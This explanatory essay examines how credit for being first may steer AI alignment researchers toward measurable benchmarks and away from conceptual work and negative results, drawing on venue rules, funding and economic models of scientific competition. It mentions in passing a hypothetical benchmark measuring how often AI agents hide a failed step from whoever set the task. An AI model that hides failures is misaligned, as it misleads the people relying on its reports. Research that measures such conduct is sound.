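# How credit for being first affects what AI alignment researchers study and publish

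## Credit for being first, and how alignment research is published

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Like other scientists, alignment researchers earn credit from their peers in the form of citations and reputation, which help them get jobs and grants. Under an old scientific norm called the priority rule, all or most of the credit for a result goes to whoever makes it public first. This norm may draw alignment researchers towards problems with quick, checkable scores, and away from slow conceptual work and from reporting that something failed. It is hard to tell how strong this effect is, if it exists, because several other pressures push researchers the same way.

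### The priority rule

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the rule in 1957, by comparing a discovery to a piece of property. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, retell the comparison. Until a scientist tells somebody, the discovery belongs to that scientist alone, and in that state it is nearly worthless: it builds no reputation and nobody else can use it. So the scientist publishes, and from then on anyone may use the result. In return the scientist expects others to acknowledge where it came from, and that acknowledgement is the only property the scientist has left. (Merton's phrase, which Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, put at the head of their paper, was that property rights in science become "whittled down to just this one".)

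None of this explains why the first scientist should get nearly all of the credit. If two people find the same thing independently, a month apart, both did the work. The economist Paul David offers one answer in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (2003). He argues that an employer can check that a researcher turns up at the laboratory and gives the lectures, but can't judge research by effort alone, so any reward beyond a basic salary has to depend on results. A second paper that repeats the first one exactly is worth much less than the first, whereas a second miner's ton of coal earns about as much as the first miner's.

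In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) argues that the priority rule serves society by spreading resources across competing research programmes, and that it does this especially well where any success after the first brings little further benefit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes the first finding was right. If published findings often fail to replicate, a second team's work is valuable, and the rule discourages it. This objection has some force in alignment, where much research reaches readers before peer review.

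Another team *scoops* a researcher by publishing the same or a very similar result first. The *priority premium* is the extra credit the first team gets over the second for the same result. In the extreme case, *winner-take-all*, the second team gets nothing. Vale and Hyman trace the strict form of this rule to François Arago, secretary of the French Academy of Sciences in the early nineteenth century. Real cases tend to be milder. Darwin and Wallace both get credit for natural selection, but Darwin gets more because of the evidence in *On the Origin of Species*, as Wallace accepted. Hill and Stein studied races between biologists to work out the shapes of proteins, and found that the losing paper still received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

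The larger the premium for being first, the harder people race. Hill and Stein point out that nobody would have a reason to hurry if credit were split evenly. As the split approaches winner-take-all, competition gets fierce, which encourages effort and quick disclosure but also has bad effects. *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand*, a 2012 Scientific American editorial, lists secrecy and sloppy practice among them.

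### Where alignment work appears

To get credit for being first, a researcher needs a dated record of the result and other people who believe it. Vale and Hyman call these two steps disclosure and validation. Disclosure happens at one moment and should put the full data and methods, with a time stamp, in a stable and widely recognised place. Peers then validate the work by checking it, citing it and building on it, which can take years and often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. Biology journals traditionally handled disclosure and the first round of validation together. In alignment, the two steps happen in different venues, and some venues do hardly any validation.

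Researchers usually establish the date of a claim by posting a paper on arXiv, which shows when each paper was posted. arXiv is a server for preprints, papers that authors make public before peer review. Posting there certifies little, though arXiv does penalize the worst abuses. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who leave unchecked chatbot output in a paper, such as citations to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. In computer science, arXiv now accepts review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. So a researcher with a new test for AI systems can have a dated claim almost as soon as the paper is ready, while one who writes an essay on what the test ought to measure may wait months. Conceptual work in the form of theorems avoids this delay because it doesn't count as a position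 paper.

Acceptance at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML formally certifies a paper. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors submit anonymously, and reviewers must keep submissions confidential and may not use the ideas in them until they become public. Submitting a paper therefore doesn't publicly establish who had an idea first, but NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their names, which establishes the date. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, about one in four.

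Authors at NeurIPS must also say what type of contribution they are making. Two of the types are "Concept & Feasibility", for risky ideas with preliminary results, and "Negative Results". The organisers warn that they expect the bar to be high for these two, and give no such warning for the other types. Papers on evaluations and datasets have a separate track with its own reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). A pilot track for position papers accepted 40 of roughly 500 submissions in 2025, though a pilot is weak evidence of what NeurIPS will do once the track is established. None of these rules concerns who was first, so they would make a benchmark easier to publish even if researchers never scooped each other.

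Many alignment researchers find conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference opens.

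A good deal of alignment work is published first or only on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Posts are dated, and criticism can arrive very quickly. Certification is informal. Readers argue in the comments, and membership of the Alignment Forum serves as a kind of credential. Even professional alignment researchers have to gain "significant trust" from existing members to join, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

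The companies that build the most advanced models also publish their own reports and blog posts. The company picks the date, and its own staff decide what to publish, which affects what results other people see. Outsiders often lack access to the model, so they may be unable to repeat the work even when the write-up is clear.

With so many venues, a publication date establishes priority only among people who read the venue where it appears. Vale and Hyman describe biologists who feared that a preprint would get them scooped, because rivals might not read or cite it. Physicists had less to fear because they check arXiv every morning. Alignment has some readers who follow the venues where work first appears and others who don't. Transformer reports complaints from academic language researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network)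 "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. When that happens, two people can each get credit for the same idea from different audiences, which weakens the priority rule because the second person to find it loses less.

### Who pays

Credit matters only to the extent that it leads to jobs and money. In David's description of academic science, the link is close, and recognition brings promotion, a higher salary and easier access to research resources. Alignment researchers work for three types of employer, and the link probably differs between them. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the best models and pay the most; an average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which tests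 new models for dangerous abilities, offer more freedom. Universities offer the most intellectual autonomy but the least computing power.

US federal agencies fund little alignment research, so the non-profits rely on a small group of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The same donors pay for much of the training for new researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

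In a field this small, people often know who did what without consulting a date stamp. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. The AI professor David Krueger, who asked alignment researchers outside universities why they avoid academic venues, heard among other things that everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague. Such people have little to gain from a publicly dated claim. A newcomer whom nobody knows has much more to gain, so if priority does shape behaviour in alignment, it ought to show up most among the thousands now trying to get in. (That is a guess from how the hiring works; nothing in Transformer's reporting tests it.)

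### Three claims that can fail separately

The suspicion about credit for being first bundles together three claims:

1. **Problem choice.** It moves researchers towards measurable problems, on which progress shows up as a score or test that others can check quickly. It moves them away from conceptual work, which clarifies what a problem is or builds theory for it, and whose value may take years to judge.
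2. **Timing.** It makes them release work before the work has matured.
3. **Release.** It keeps some results from coming out at all, above all negative results: findings that a method failed, an effect was absent, a published claim did not hold, or a goal is impossible.

It isn't obvious that credit for being first draws researchers to measurable problems. Hill and Stein suggest that being scooped may do more harm when a question has one right answer, because the second paper is then a close substitute for the first. Many measurable problems seem to be of this kind, so a researcher who fears being scooped has a reason to avoid them and take up a conceptual question that nobody else is working on. If researchers are drawn to measurable problems anyway, something must outweigh that fear. Most likely, it is that credit for solving a measurable problem comes soon, with little argument about who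 deserves it.

Competing for credit could lead researchers to publish six months too early, even if they worked on the same problems they would have picked anyway. Publishing early could also be useful, and David counts rapid disclosure among the main benefits of the reward system. A forum post takes an afternoon, so a researcher who would never polish a failed method for a conference might still tell people about it, and could get credit for being the first to report the failure.

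### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose that no other team could possibly publish the same result. Any pressure that came from priority would disappear, and these would remain:

- **A taste for novelty or for positive findings.** Editors and reviewers may prefer new topics, or experiments that worked, when no race is on. Novelty is the hardest of these to separate from priority, because an editor who turns down the second paper on a discovery is also the person who makes the premium real.
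- **Ease of checking.** A busy reviewer or employer can assess a score faster than a definition.
- **Funders' preferences.** Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and put it down to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of associated grantmakers.
- **Short AI timelines.** Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may see writing papers at all as standing around.
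- **Company interests.** An employer may hold back a result that embarrasses it or helps a competitor.

### An invented case

Ines, an imaginary researcher at a non-profit, has a one-year grant and two ideas. One is a benchmark, a standard test of how often AI agents hide a failed step from the person who set the task. She could finish it in four months. The other is a two-year attempt to work out what it should mean for an AI system to defer to a person who can't follow its plans.

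She leans towards the benchmark even before she thinks about rivals. Her grant runs out in twelve months, and the funder will ask what she has produced. A hiring panel can read a table of scores in ten minutes, but very few people could judge her account of deference, and they might need years to do it. Reviewers like new tests, particularly ones that show models behaving badly. She also thinks human-level AI may be three years off, in which case a two-year project could finish too late to be useful. That last reason would matter to her even if she got no credit for her work.

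Wanting credit for being first gives her reasons to choose either project. The benchmark would let her publish a claim to being first by summer, whereas somebody could post the deference project's central idea on LessWrong during the two years before she publishes it. But as far as she knows, nobody else is working on deference, while many people are building benchmarks.

She picks the benchmark. In the second month she hears that another group is building nearly the same one. She drops a planned comparison with human workers, tests four models instead of twelve, and posts the preprint six weeks early. A month later she reruns the other group's test and finds that its main effect disappears when she rewords the instructions. She never writes this up. Part of the reason may be that checking someone else's result brings little credit, but the preference for positive findings may also play a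 part. If she worked for an AI company and the benchmark had made its product look bad, the company might have blocked the benchmark paper as well.

Ines's choice of the benchmark doesn't by itself show whether credit for being first influenced her. The six weeks she cut after hearing about the other group are much better evidence.

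## Models of which problem a researcher chooses

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of choices like the one Ines faced. In most of them, researchers pick the project with the most expected credit, and the modeller works out how researchers end up spread across projects. Under the models' assumptions, credit for being first often moves people away from the popular problem, but the models can't show what alignment researchers actually do.

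### Two routes to one discovery

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to find the structure of one very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of tinker toys. They all agree that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only guessing would have worked.

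The community should have split its chemists between the two methods. To work out the best split, Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that the method delivers the answer when n people use it. In the simplest version this chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is a ceiling that depends on how promising the method is, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches that ceiling as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. With N chemists and ceilings p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the first method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. This is fewer than all N chemists unless the second method is nearly hopeless or the community is tiny.

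Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, which goes to one person. A chemist's chance of winning is the chance that their method works, divided by the number of people using it. When too many chemists use X-rays, one of them can improve their chance by switching to tinker toys, even though X-rays are the better method. If each method's chance of working rises quickly as people join, the chemists divide between the two methods roughly in proportion to their ceilings.

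An invented example shows how well this can work. There are 90 chemists, the ceilings are 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for tinker toys, and k = 0.2. If everyone uses X-rays, the better method, the community's chance of finding the structure is 0.6. If the chemists seek the prize, 60 use X-rays and 30 use tinker toys, which raises the chance to just under 0.9. The best possible split, about 47 to 43, adds less than 0.001 to that.

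If a method needs a critical mass of researchers to make progress, a large community can get stuck with everyone working on another method, because one researcher who switches achieves almost nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Some conceptual work in alignment may have this problem, if a new framework is useless until several people have criticised and extended it. A funder who hires a team could then start work that no individual credit-seeker would.

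Strevens goes further and claims that giving the whole reward to the first discoverer is close to the best scheme available. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain that he compares this priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much their joining a project raises its chance of success. Both schemes divide scientists between projects, but the priority rule puts more of them on the more promising project, which in his model is nearer the optimum. Under the priority rule, someone on the weaker project is rewarded only if the stronger one hasn't already succeeded. Since a second discovery of the same thing adds little, this discounts the weaker project about as much as society should.

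The chemists in Kitcher's model and the scientists in Strevens's compete to make the same discovery by different methods. Ines's benchmark and her account of deference were different discoveries, and finishing one would not have changed the value of the other.

### Ten researchers and two problems

Suppose ten equally able researchers each choose between a measurable problem worth 1 and a conceptual problem worth 3. Anyone who takes up the measurable problem solves it with a chance of 0.5. For the conceptual problem the chance is 0.1. All the credit for a problem goes to whoever solves it first, and the people working on it are equally likely to be that person. If n people work on a problem that each of them solves with chance p, then each expects credit of

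value × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / n.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them in alignment. The "total value" column is the whole group's expected output.

| On measurable | On conceptual | Credit each expects, measurable | Credit each expects, conceptual | Conceptual, if recognised half the time | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 2.46 |
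| 3 | 7 | 0.292 | 0.224 | 0.112 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.123 | 2.20 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.136 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.285 | 0.143 | 1.57 |

The group does best with two researchers on the measurable problem and eight on the conceptual one, but researchers who want credit won't keep to that split. One of the eight can raise their expected credit from 0.214 to 0.292 by switching to the measurable problem. A second can then raise theirs from 0.224 to 0.234. A third would drop from 0.234 to 0.194 by switching, so the researchers settle with four on the measurable problem and six on the conceptual one.

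Researchers overshoot because they expect more in credit than they add to what the group produces. The third person on the measurable problem expects 0.292 in credit but adds only 0.125. The difference is credit that the two people already there would otherwise have won. This gap grows fastest on the problem that a few people can nearly finish by themselves, which in this example is the measurable one.

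Winner-take-all credit therefore puts two too many people on the measurable problem, and the group loses about 5 percent of its best total. If everyone who solved a problem instead got full credit, no matter how many others also solved it, each researcher would expect 0.5 from the measurable problem and 0.3 from the conceptual one. All ten would choose the measurable problem, and the total would fall to about 1. Under the priority rule, six of them choose the conceptual problem, because crowding lowers the credit each person can expect from a popular problem. A milder premium for being first, like the one Hill and Stein found among structural biologists, would push people away from popular problems less strongly.

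Next, suppose other researchers recognise a conceptual solution only half the time, perhaps because it's hard to follow or because its value shows only after everyone has moved on. The expected credit for solving the conceptual problem halves, and the researchers settle with seven on the other problem and three on the conceptual one. The total is now 27 percent below the best. Winner-take-all credit had already moved two people away from the conceptual problem, and the lack of recognition moves three more and does far more damage. Even if a solution nobody recognises is also no use to the world, the best split would put seven people on the conceptual problem, and credit would still put only three there.

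To get credit for a result, a researcher must reach it before anyone else, and other people must be able to tell that she did. The priority rule covers only the first condition. Ines's benchmark was easy to recognise and easy to scoop, while her deference project was hard to recognise and hard to scoop. If alignment researchers do crowd onto measurable problems, as some of them complain, ease of recognition explains this better than the priority rule alone. In this example, the priority rule pushes researchers away from the measurable problem, because they are more likely to be scooped on it.

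In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) start from two old complaints, that certain questions get too much credit and that certain researchers do. In the journal version, they show that each of these apparent faults can make a research community more productive.

The ten researchers can also illustrate the complaint about questions. Suppose everyone recognises a conceptual solution, and colleagues give the solver credit worth 5 although the solution's true value is 3. Two researchers then choose the conceptual problem and eight choose the other, which is the best split. Any credit from about 4.1 to 5.5 would produce it, because the extra credit offsets the crowding on the other problem. If colleagues recognise only half of the conceptual solutions, they have to give about 10 for each one they recognise, more than three times its true value, to get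 the same result. Someone who thinks a famous theoretical result in alignment gets far more attention than it deserves may therefore be right, and the excess may still be useful.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) points out that in some ordinary cases in Kleinberg and Oren's model, adjusting credit can't produce the best division of researchers among problems. The model also leaves out time, so it can't represent a researcher who needs a result before a grant runs out.

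### Entering a race against stronger rivals

In Bergstrom and colleagues' own model, scientists can stay out of a race altogether. A big problem appears, everyone agrees that it matters, and each scientist decides whether to drop their everyday work and go after it. Entering has a fixed cost, such as learning new techniques or equipping a laboratory. Scientists also differ in what the paper calls scientific capital, which covers ability, money and connections. A scientist's chance of finishing first is their share of the total capital among those who enter. The scientist therefore expects

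(prize − everyday work given up) × share of capital − entry cost.

The amount of everyday work given up depends on how hard the problem is and how valuable that work was.

In the paper's example, three palaeolinguists consider racing to decode symbols from an Australian cave. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize minus the work given up comes to 15, and it costs 4 to enter. If Alice and Bob enter, they expect to gain 6 and 1. If Carol joined them, she would have 4/19 of the total capital and expect to lose 0.84, so she stays out. The numbers also allow Alice and Carol to enter while Bob stays out. Bergstrom and colleagues think this less plausible, because Carol would lose more than Bob by mistakenly entering a race that the other two had already joined. They prove more generally that the scientists with the most capital enter and the rest carry on with their usual work.

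From society's point of view, either too many or too few scientists may enter. Scientists care about their own chance of finishing first, whereas society cares about how much sooner one more person would bring the solution. (Whether to publish partial results along the way also affects who enters, which belongs with the models of sharing.)

In alignment, the resources needed to start on a problem may matter as much as the rivals. If Carol had to spend 3 instead of 4 to enter, she would expect a small gain and would join, even against two stronger competitors. Many benchmarks take few resources to start. A conceptual question needs hardly any computing power, but it can take a year of reading before a newcomer has anything to add. Newcomers might therefore choose crowded benchmarks simply because they have the resources to try. But some measurable problems need large amounts of computing power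 or access to unreleased models, and there a newcomer is in Carol's original position.

The model also fits alignment badly because Carol has respectable everyday research to go back to, while somebody trying to get a first job in alignment may have none. Staying out of a race is then worse for them than it is in the model, so they may enter races they expect to lose.

### Laboratories that found new laboratories

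Safe projects could also take over a field without any researcher deciding to avoid risk. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates 100 laboratories, each permanently safe or risky. A safe laboratory succeeds in 80 percent of its projects and earns 1 unit of credit for each success. A risky laboratory earns more for each success, from 2 to 20 units depending on the run, but succeeds less often. Depending on the settings, between a quarter and a half of the risky laboratories never succeed.

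After each round of research, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another random sample then founds a new one of its own type, as happens when a successful professor's student gets a job. O'Connor ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 1,000 rounds in each run, and recorded which type was left.

Safe laboratories didn't always win, even when they earned more on average. In one setting the two types took over equally often, although risky laboratories averaged only about 0.5 units a round and safe ones averaged 0.8. Risky laboratories' results vary far more, so the very best performers tend to be risky, and the best performers' students get the jobs. Tougher competition for places strengthened this effect. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that severe competition makes science more conservative. O'Connor's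 simulations suggest the opposite, at least when practices spread this way, although competition might still make individual scientists more cautious.

Safe science did win when successful risk-takers couldn't pass their success on. In O'Connor's example, a student of an economist who models household bargaining can continue the same work, but a student of Einstein's may not be able to repeat what Einstein did. In some runs, each new risky laboratory drew a new chance of success instead of inheriting that of its parent laboratory. A very successful risky laboratory then placed students who were no better than other risk-takers, and its line tended to die out.

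O'Connor's model might apply to alignment. A mentor can teach a newcomer to build an evaluation in a few months, and the newcomer can then build another. It is much less clear how to teach somebody to notice that everyone has been asking the wrong question. If measurable work is easier to teach, it would spread through mentoring even if newcomers had no preference between the two kinds of work. This application is speculative, and O'Connor offers the model only as a way that conservatism could arise.

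In O'Connor's simulation, credit depends only on success, and no laboratory can scoop another because two laboratories can't find the same thing. The model is therefore evidence that rewarding success and then hiring from successful groups can favour safe work even without a contest to be first.

### Credit that follows connections

All of these models give credit to the person who earned it, or at least to someone with a fair chance of earning it. Merton noticed that well-known scientists tend to get more credit than obscure ones for the same achievement, and called this the Matthew effect. Scientists generally regard it as a fault, including the eminent ones who benefit from it. Strevens (2006) argues in *The role of the Matthew effect in science* that it allocates credit fairly, and Kleinberg and Oren find that it can be productive.

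Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, are less reassured. They point out that a scientific community rarely meets to decide who was first. Individual scientists come to associate a discovery with a name as they hear about it, and prestige follows once enough of them use the same name. For example, social scientists call the checkerboard model of segregation the Schelling model, after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda's more general version appeared in the previous issue of the same journal and dated back to a dissertation from twenty years earlier. But Schelling also wrote a widely read book.

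In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, 100 scientists form a network in which newcomers tend to connect to people who already have many connections. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. The others hear about it one by one, each from the nearest person who already has a view, and credit whichever discoverer that person credits. A discoverer gets the prestige if two thirds of the network credit them. Scientists who entered early had more connections and won more often. When one social group had entered the field before another, its members won 42.3 percent of contests against the later group and lost 16.7 percent, with the rest tied. The groups were equally good at research, and nobody was biased against the later one when assigning credit. If the later group remained a tenth of the field and people strongly preferred to connect with their own group, the gap could last indefinitely.

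This undermines Strevens's conclusion because his scientists divide themselves well between programmes only if they expect to get credit for their discoveries. Rubin and Schneider started a community at the best division between two research programmes, with 70 people on the stronger one and 30 on the weaker. Newcomers then chose a programme based on its chance of success and how often members of their own group had recently won credit there. The community quickly moved away from the best division. The strength of people's preference for their own group made some difference, but the shift was substantial in every case. Rubin and Schneider report only how far the community ended up from the best division, so we can't tell whether the stronger programme had too many people or too few.

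They mention that less established scientists might choose a less promising programme because fewer well-connected people work there to take the credit. In alignment, an unknown researcher might therefore choose a neglected conceptual question. But an unknown researcher may also find it harder to get anyone to read a conceptual argument, whereas people who don't know the researcher can check a benchmark result by rerunning it. Which effect matters more probably depends on the topic.

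### How well the assumptions fit alignment

Researchers avoid crowded problems only if they know which problems are crowded. If each of the ten researchers believed they were working alone, each would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and all ten would choose the measurable problem, whatever the rule about being first. Muldoon and Weisberg tested the effect of this kind of ignorance in models like Kitcher's and Strevens's. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain distance. The scientists chose between two projects with equal payoffs, one of which needed more people to reach its full chance of success. With full information, a good number of scientists chose the harder project. When each could see only about a third of the field, most chose the easier one. When each could see less than about an eighth, nobody chose the harder one.

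These simulations used Strevens's Marge reward scheme. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse, but don't report simulating this. In separate runs, they let scientists disagree about how hard the projects were. With 500 scientists, the errors again favoured the easier project, but with 50 they favoured the harder one, which about 17 percent of the scientists wrongly chose. This difference matters for alignment, where only a few dozen people may be working on a given question.

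Some alignment researchers surely know what others are working on, since many of them are friends or colleagues. But companies keep unfinished projects private, and newcomers to interpretability have rediscovered methods that academics had already published. A newcomer probably underestimates the competition, and so is less deterred from popular topics than a well-connected researcher would be.

The models also start from a list of problems that everyone can see. Bergstrom and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how hard the problem is and how capable each rival is. These assumptions fit a public benchmark fairly well, since the task and the best score so far are published, but they fit conceptual work badly, because part of that work is deciding what the problem is. Ines didn't pick her question about deference from a list, and there is no agreed prize to divide by the number of entrants.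 None of these models can explain much about what draws a person to invent a new problem.

Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", which is probably the assumption that fits conceptual alignment work worst. If somebody proves that no training method of a certain type can guarantee a certain property, other people can check the proof, perhaps quickly, but deciding whether that property is the one that matters for safety takes longer. The assumption can also fail for measurable problems. Anyone can check that a model scored 90 percent, but the score may not hold up when someone rewords the questions, or the benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Researchers can therefore get credit quickly for benchmark work that doesn't deserve it, which would make the pull towards measurable problems stronger than in the ten-researcher example.

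Alignment researchers plainly aren't equally skilled, but dropping the assumption that they are doesn't always push more of them toward measurable problems. In an extreme case, an AI company with early access to a new model is certain to finish the measurable problem first. Outside researchers who know this expect no credit for working on it, so they are all better off working on the conceptual problem. If the company's advantage is smaller, or the outsiders don't know about it, fewer of them will switch to the conceptual problem.

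Most of these models leave out career deadlines. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, scientists keep working until somebody solves the problem. O'Connor concedes that young researchers often have to publish within a short time to get a job, which might favour dependable projects. The example of the ten researchers shows how much this could matter. If everyone recognises a conceptual solution, but half of the solutions would arrive after the researcher's contract has ended, the chance of solving the problem in time falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the researchers again settle at seven and three.

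## Models of when to publish and what to share

After picking a problem, a researcher has to decide when to publish and how much to share along the way. Ines posted her benchmark six weeks early, and never told anyone that another group's main effect had disappeared when she reworded its instructions. In economists' models of these two decisions, the priority rule leads researchers to publish finished results, but also to stop work too soon and keep quiet about failures.

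### Paying people to disclose

The standard defence of the priority rule is that it gives researchers a reason to publish. Any number of people can use a piece of knowledge without using it up, so it would be best if whoever discovered something told everyone. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed this defence in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues build on it in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (1996).

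A discoverer may not want to share her discovery. She can't easily sell it, because a buyer needs to know what it is before paying, and no longer needs to pay after finding out. A patent solves this problem for a new device or process, but only by stopping other people from using it freely. She could also keep the discovery secret, but the exchange Merton described, in which scientists share discoveries in return for credit, gives her a reason to share it.

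This argument works best for knowledge that can be written down in a paper. Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by experience and pass on by demonstration. A researcher could get full credit for a new training method while leaving out the tricks that made it work, and so keep a lead over anyone who tries to build on the paper.

The argument also applies only to the moment of publication. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, recall that Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in complete secrecy for eight years. He published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release the flawed version, in case somebody else repaired it and took the prize. The priority rule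 gave Wiles good reason to hide his work until he had a finished proof, which it then rewarded him for publishing.

### Rushing to finish first

Darwin complained that naming a species after the first person to describe it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this worry. Two researchers each privately make a breakthrough at an unpredictable time, then decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work but gives the other researcher more time to publish first.

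When one of two competing researchers tends to have breakthroughs sooner, that researcher also lets ideas mature for longer before publishing. This is likely because the slower researcher is at greater risk of being scooped, since the faster one has probably had the same idea already. In alignment, newcomers competing with an established team would therefore face the most pressure to rush.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) add an earlier step, in which scientists decide how much to invest in starting a project. In structural biology, this could mean the months a team spends trying to grow a protein crystal. Investing more raises the chance of getting started. Projects also differ in potential, which is roughly how much other scientists would value a perfect answer. A finished project's value is its potential multiplied by the quality of the work, and quality rises with time,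 though more and more slowly. The first team to publish gets more of the credit than the second, but the second may still get a substantial share.

A scientist with no rivals keeps working until the percentage gain in quality from a little more time has fallen to the percentage cost of delay. If Q(m) is quality after time m and r is the cost of delay, she stops when Q′(m)/Q(m) = r. When a rival may be working on the same project, Hill and Stein's appendix shows that she stops when

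Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(a − b) / [Δ(2a − g(a − b))].

Here g is the chance that the rival started, a and b are the winner's and loser's shares of the credit, and Δ is the largest gap she thinks possible between their starting dates. The extra term makes her stop sooner. It is larger when the rival is more likely to have started, when the winner's share is much larger than the loser's, and when the two probably started close together. It disappears if the winner and loser get equal credit.

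Potential doesn't appear in either condition, so a scientist with no rivals would spend as long on a minor project as on a major one. Potential matters because scientists invest more in starting the major project, which makes each of them more likely to have a rival. The most important projects therefore end up with the least time and the lowest quality. Hill and Stein later found this pattern in data on protein structures.

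Each scientist also hurries because the other does. If one plans to finish a week earlier, the other moves up by less than a week, so their planned dates settle instead of moving earlier until both publish immediately.

In alignment, the pressure to rush is probably greatest on people who test newly released AI models. When a company releases one, everyone who wants to be first to show that it hides mistakes can begin on the same day, which makes Δ small. Two people working on the same conceptual question, by contrast, may start years apart. In the theoretical model, a paper's quality is fixed at publication, but an alignment researcher can post a rough preprint and replace it a month later. Rushing does less harm if she goes back to improve the paper.

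### An illustration of when to stop

Suppose that quality after time m is 1 − e^(−m), delay costs 0.25 per unit of time, and rivals arrive at a rate of 0.75. The chance that no rival has published by time m is then e^(−0.75m). The winner gets full credit for her work and the loser gets a share s of what the winner would have got. A researcher who wants credit chooses m to maximise

e^(−0.25m) × (1 − e^(−m)) × (s + (1 − s)e^(−0.75m)).

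The first part is the loss from delay, the second is quality, and the third is the share of the credit she can expect. The last column of the table gives the loss to a society that loses the same amount from delay and doesn't care who publishes. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real field.

| Loser's share of the winner's reward | Time at which she stops | Quality | Value lost to society |
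|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (or no rivals) | 1.61 | 0.80 | none |
| 79% | 1.44 | 0.76 | 0.5% |
| 41% | 1.04 | 0.65 | 7% |
| 0% (winner-take-all) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 21% |

The loser's share of 79 percent matches the split of citations that Hill and Stein measured between winning and losing papers, and the 41 percent is closer to what structural biologists expect. At 79 percent, rushing does almost no damage, because the researcher gives up only the last and least productive stretch of work. The damage grows quickly as the loser's share falls. If researchers believe that losing is worse than it is, they decide when to stop working based on that belief.

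Quality also depends on the number of rivals. Under winner-take-all, it rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when the rate at which rivals arrive falls from 0.75 to 0.25. So a researcher working on an unfashionable conceptual question might spend nearly as long on it as she should, even if coming second would earn her nothing.

Suppose a researcher has no rivals but expects human-level AI very soon, so she loses 1 for each unit of time she delays. She also stops at a quality of 0.50, and she is right to hurry if her forecast is right. Her paper would look just like one rushed out under winner-take-all, and we could tell the two researchers apart only if circumstances changed. If the rivals dropped out, the researcher who feared losing would slow down, but the one who expected AI soon would not.

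### Smaller samples without anyone deciding to rush

Researchers in these models weigh the risk of losing a race, but Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan (2021) simulated scientists who do not. Tiokhin explains in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that these scientists differ in how large a sample they collect for each study. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect but takes longer to collect, so another scientist is more likely to publish first. Each new generation tends to copy the scientists who did best in the last one.

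When the first to publish earned more than the second, sample sizes shrank over the generations, and they shrank further when competition was more intense. In alignment, the equivalent might be testing fewer models, as Ines did when she tested four instead of twelve, or wording each question in fewer ways.

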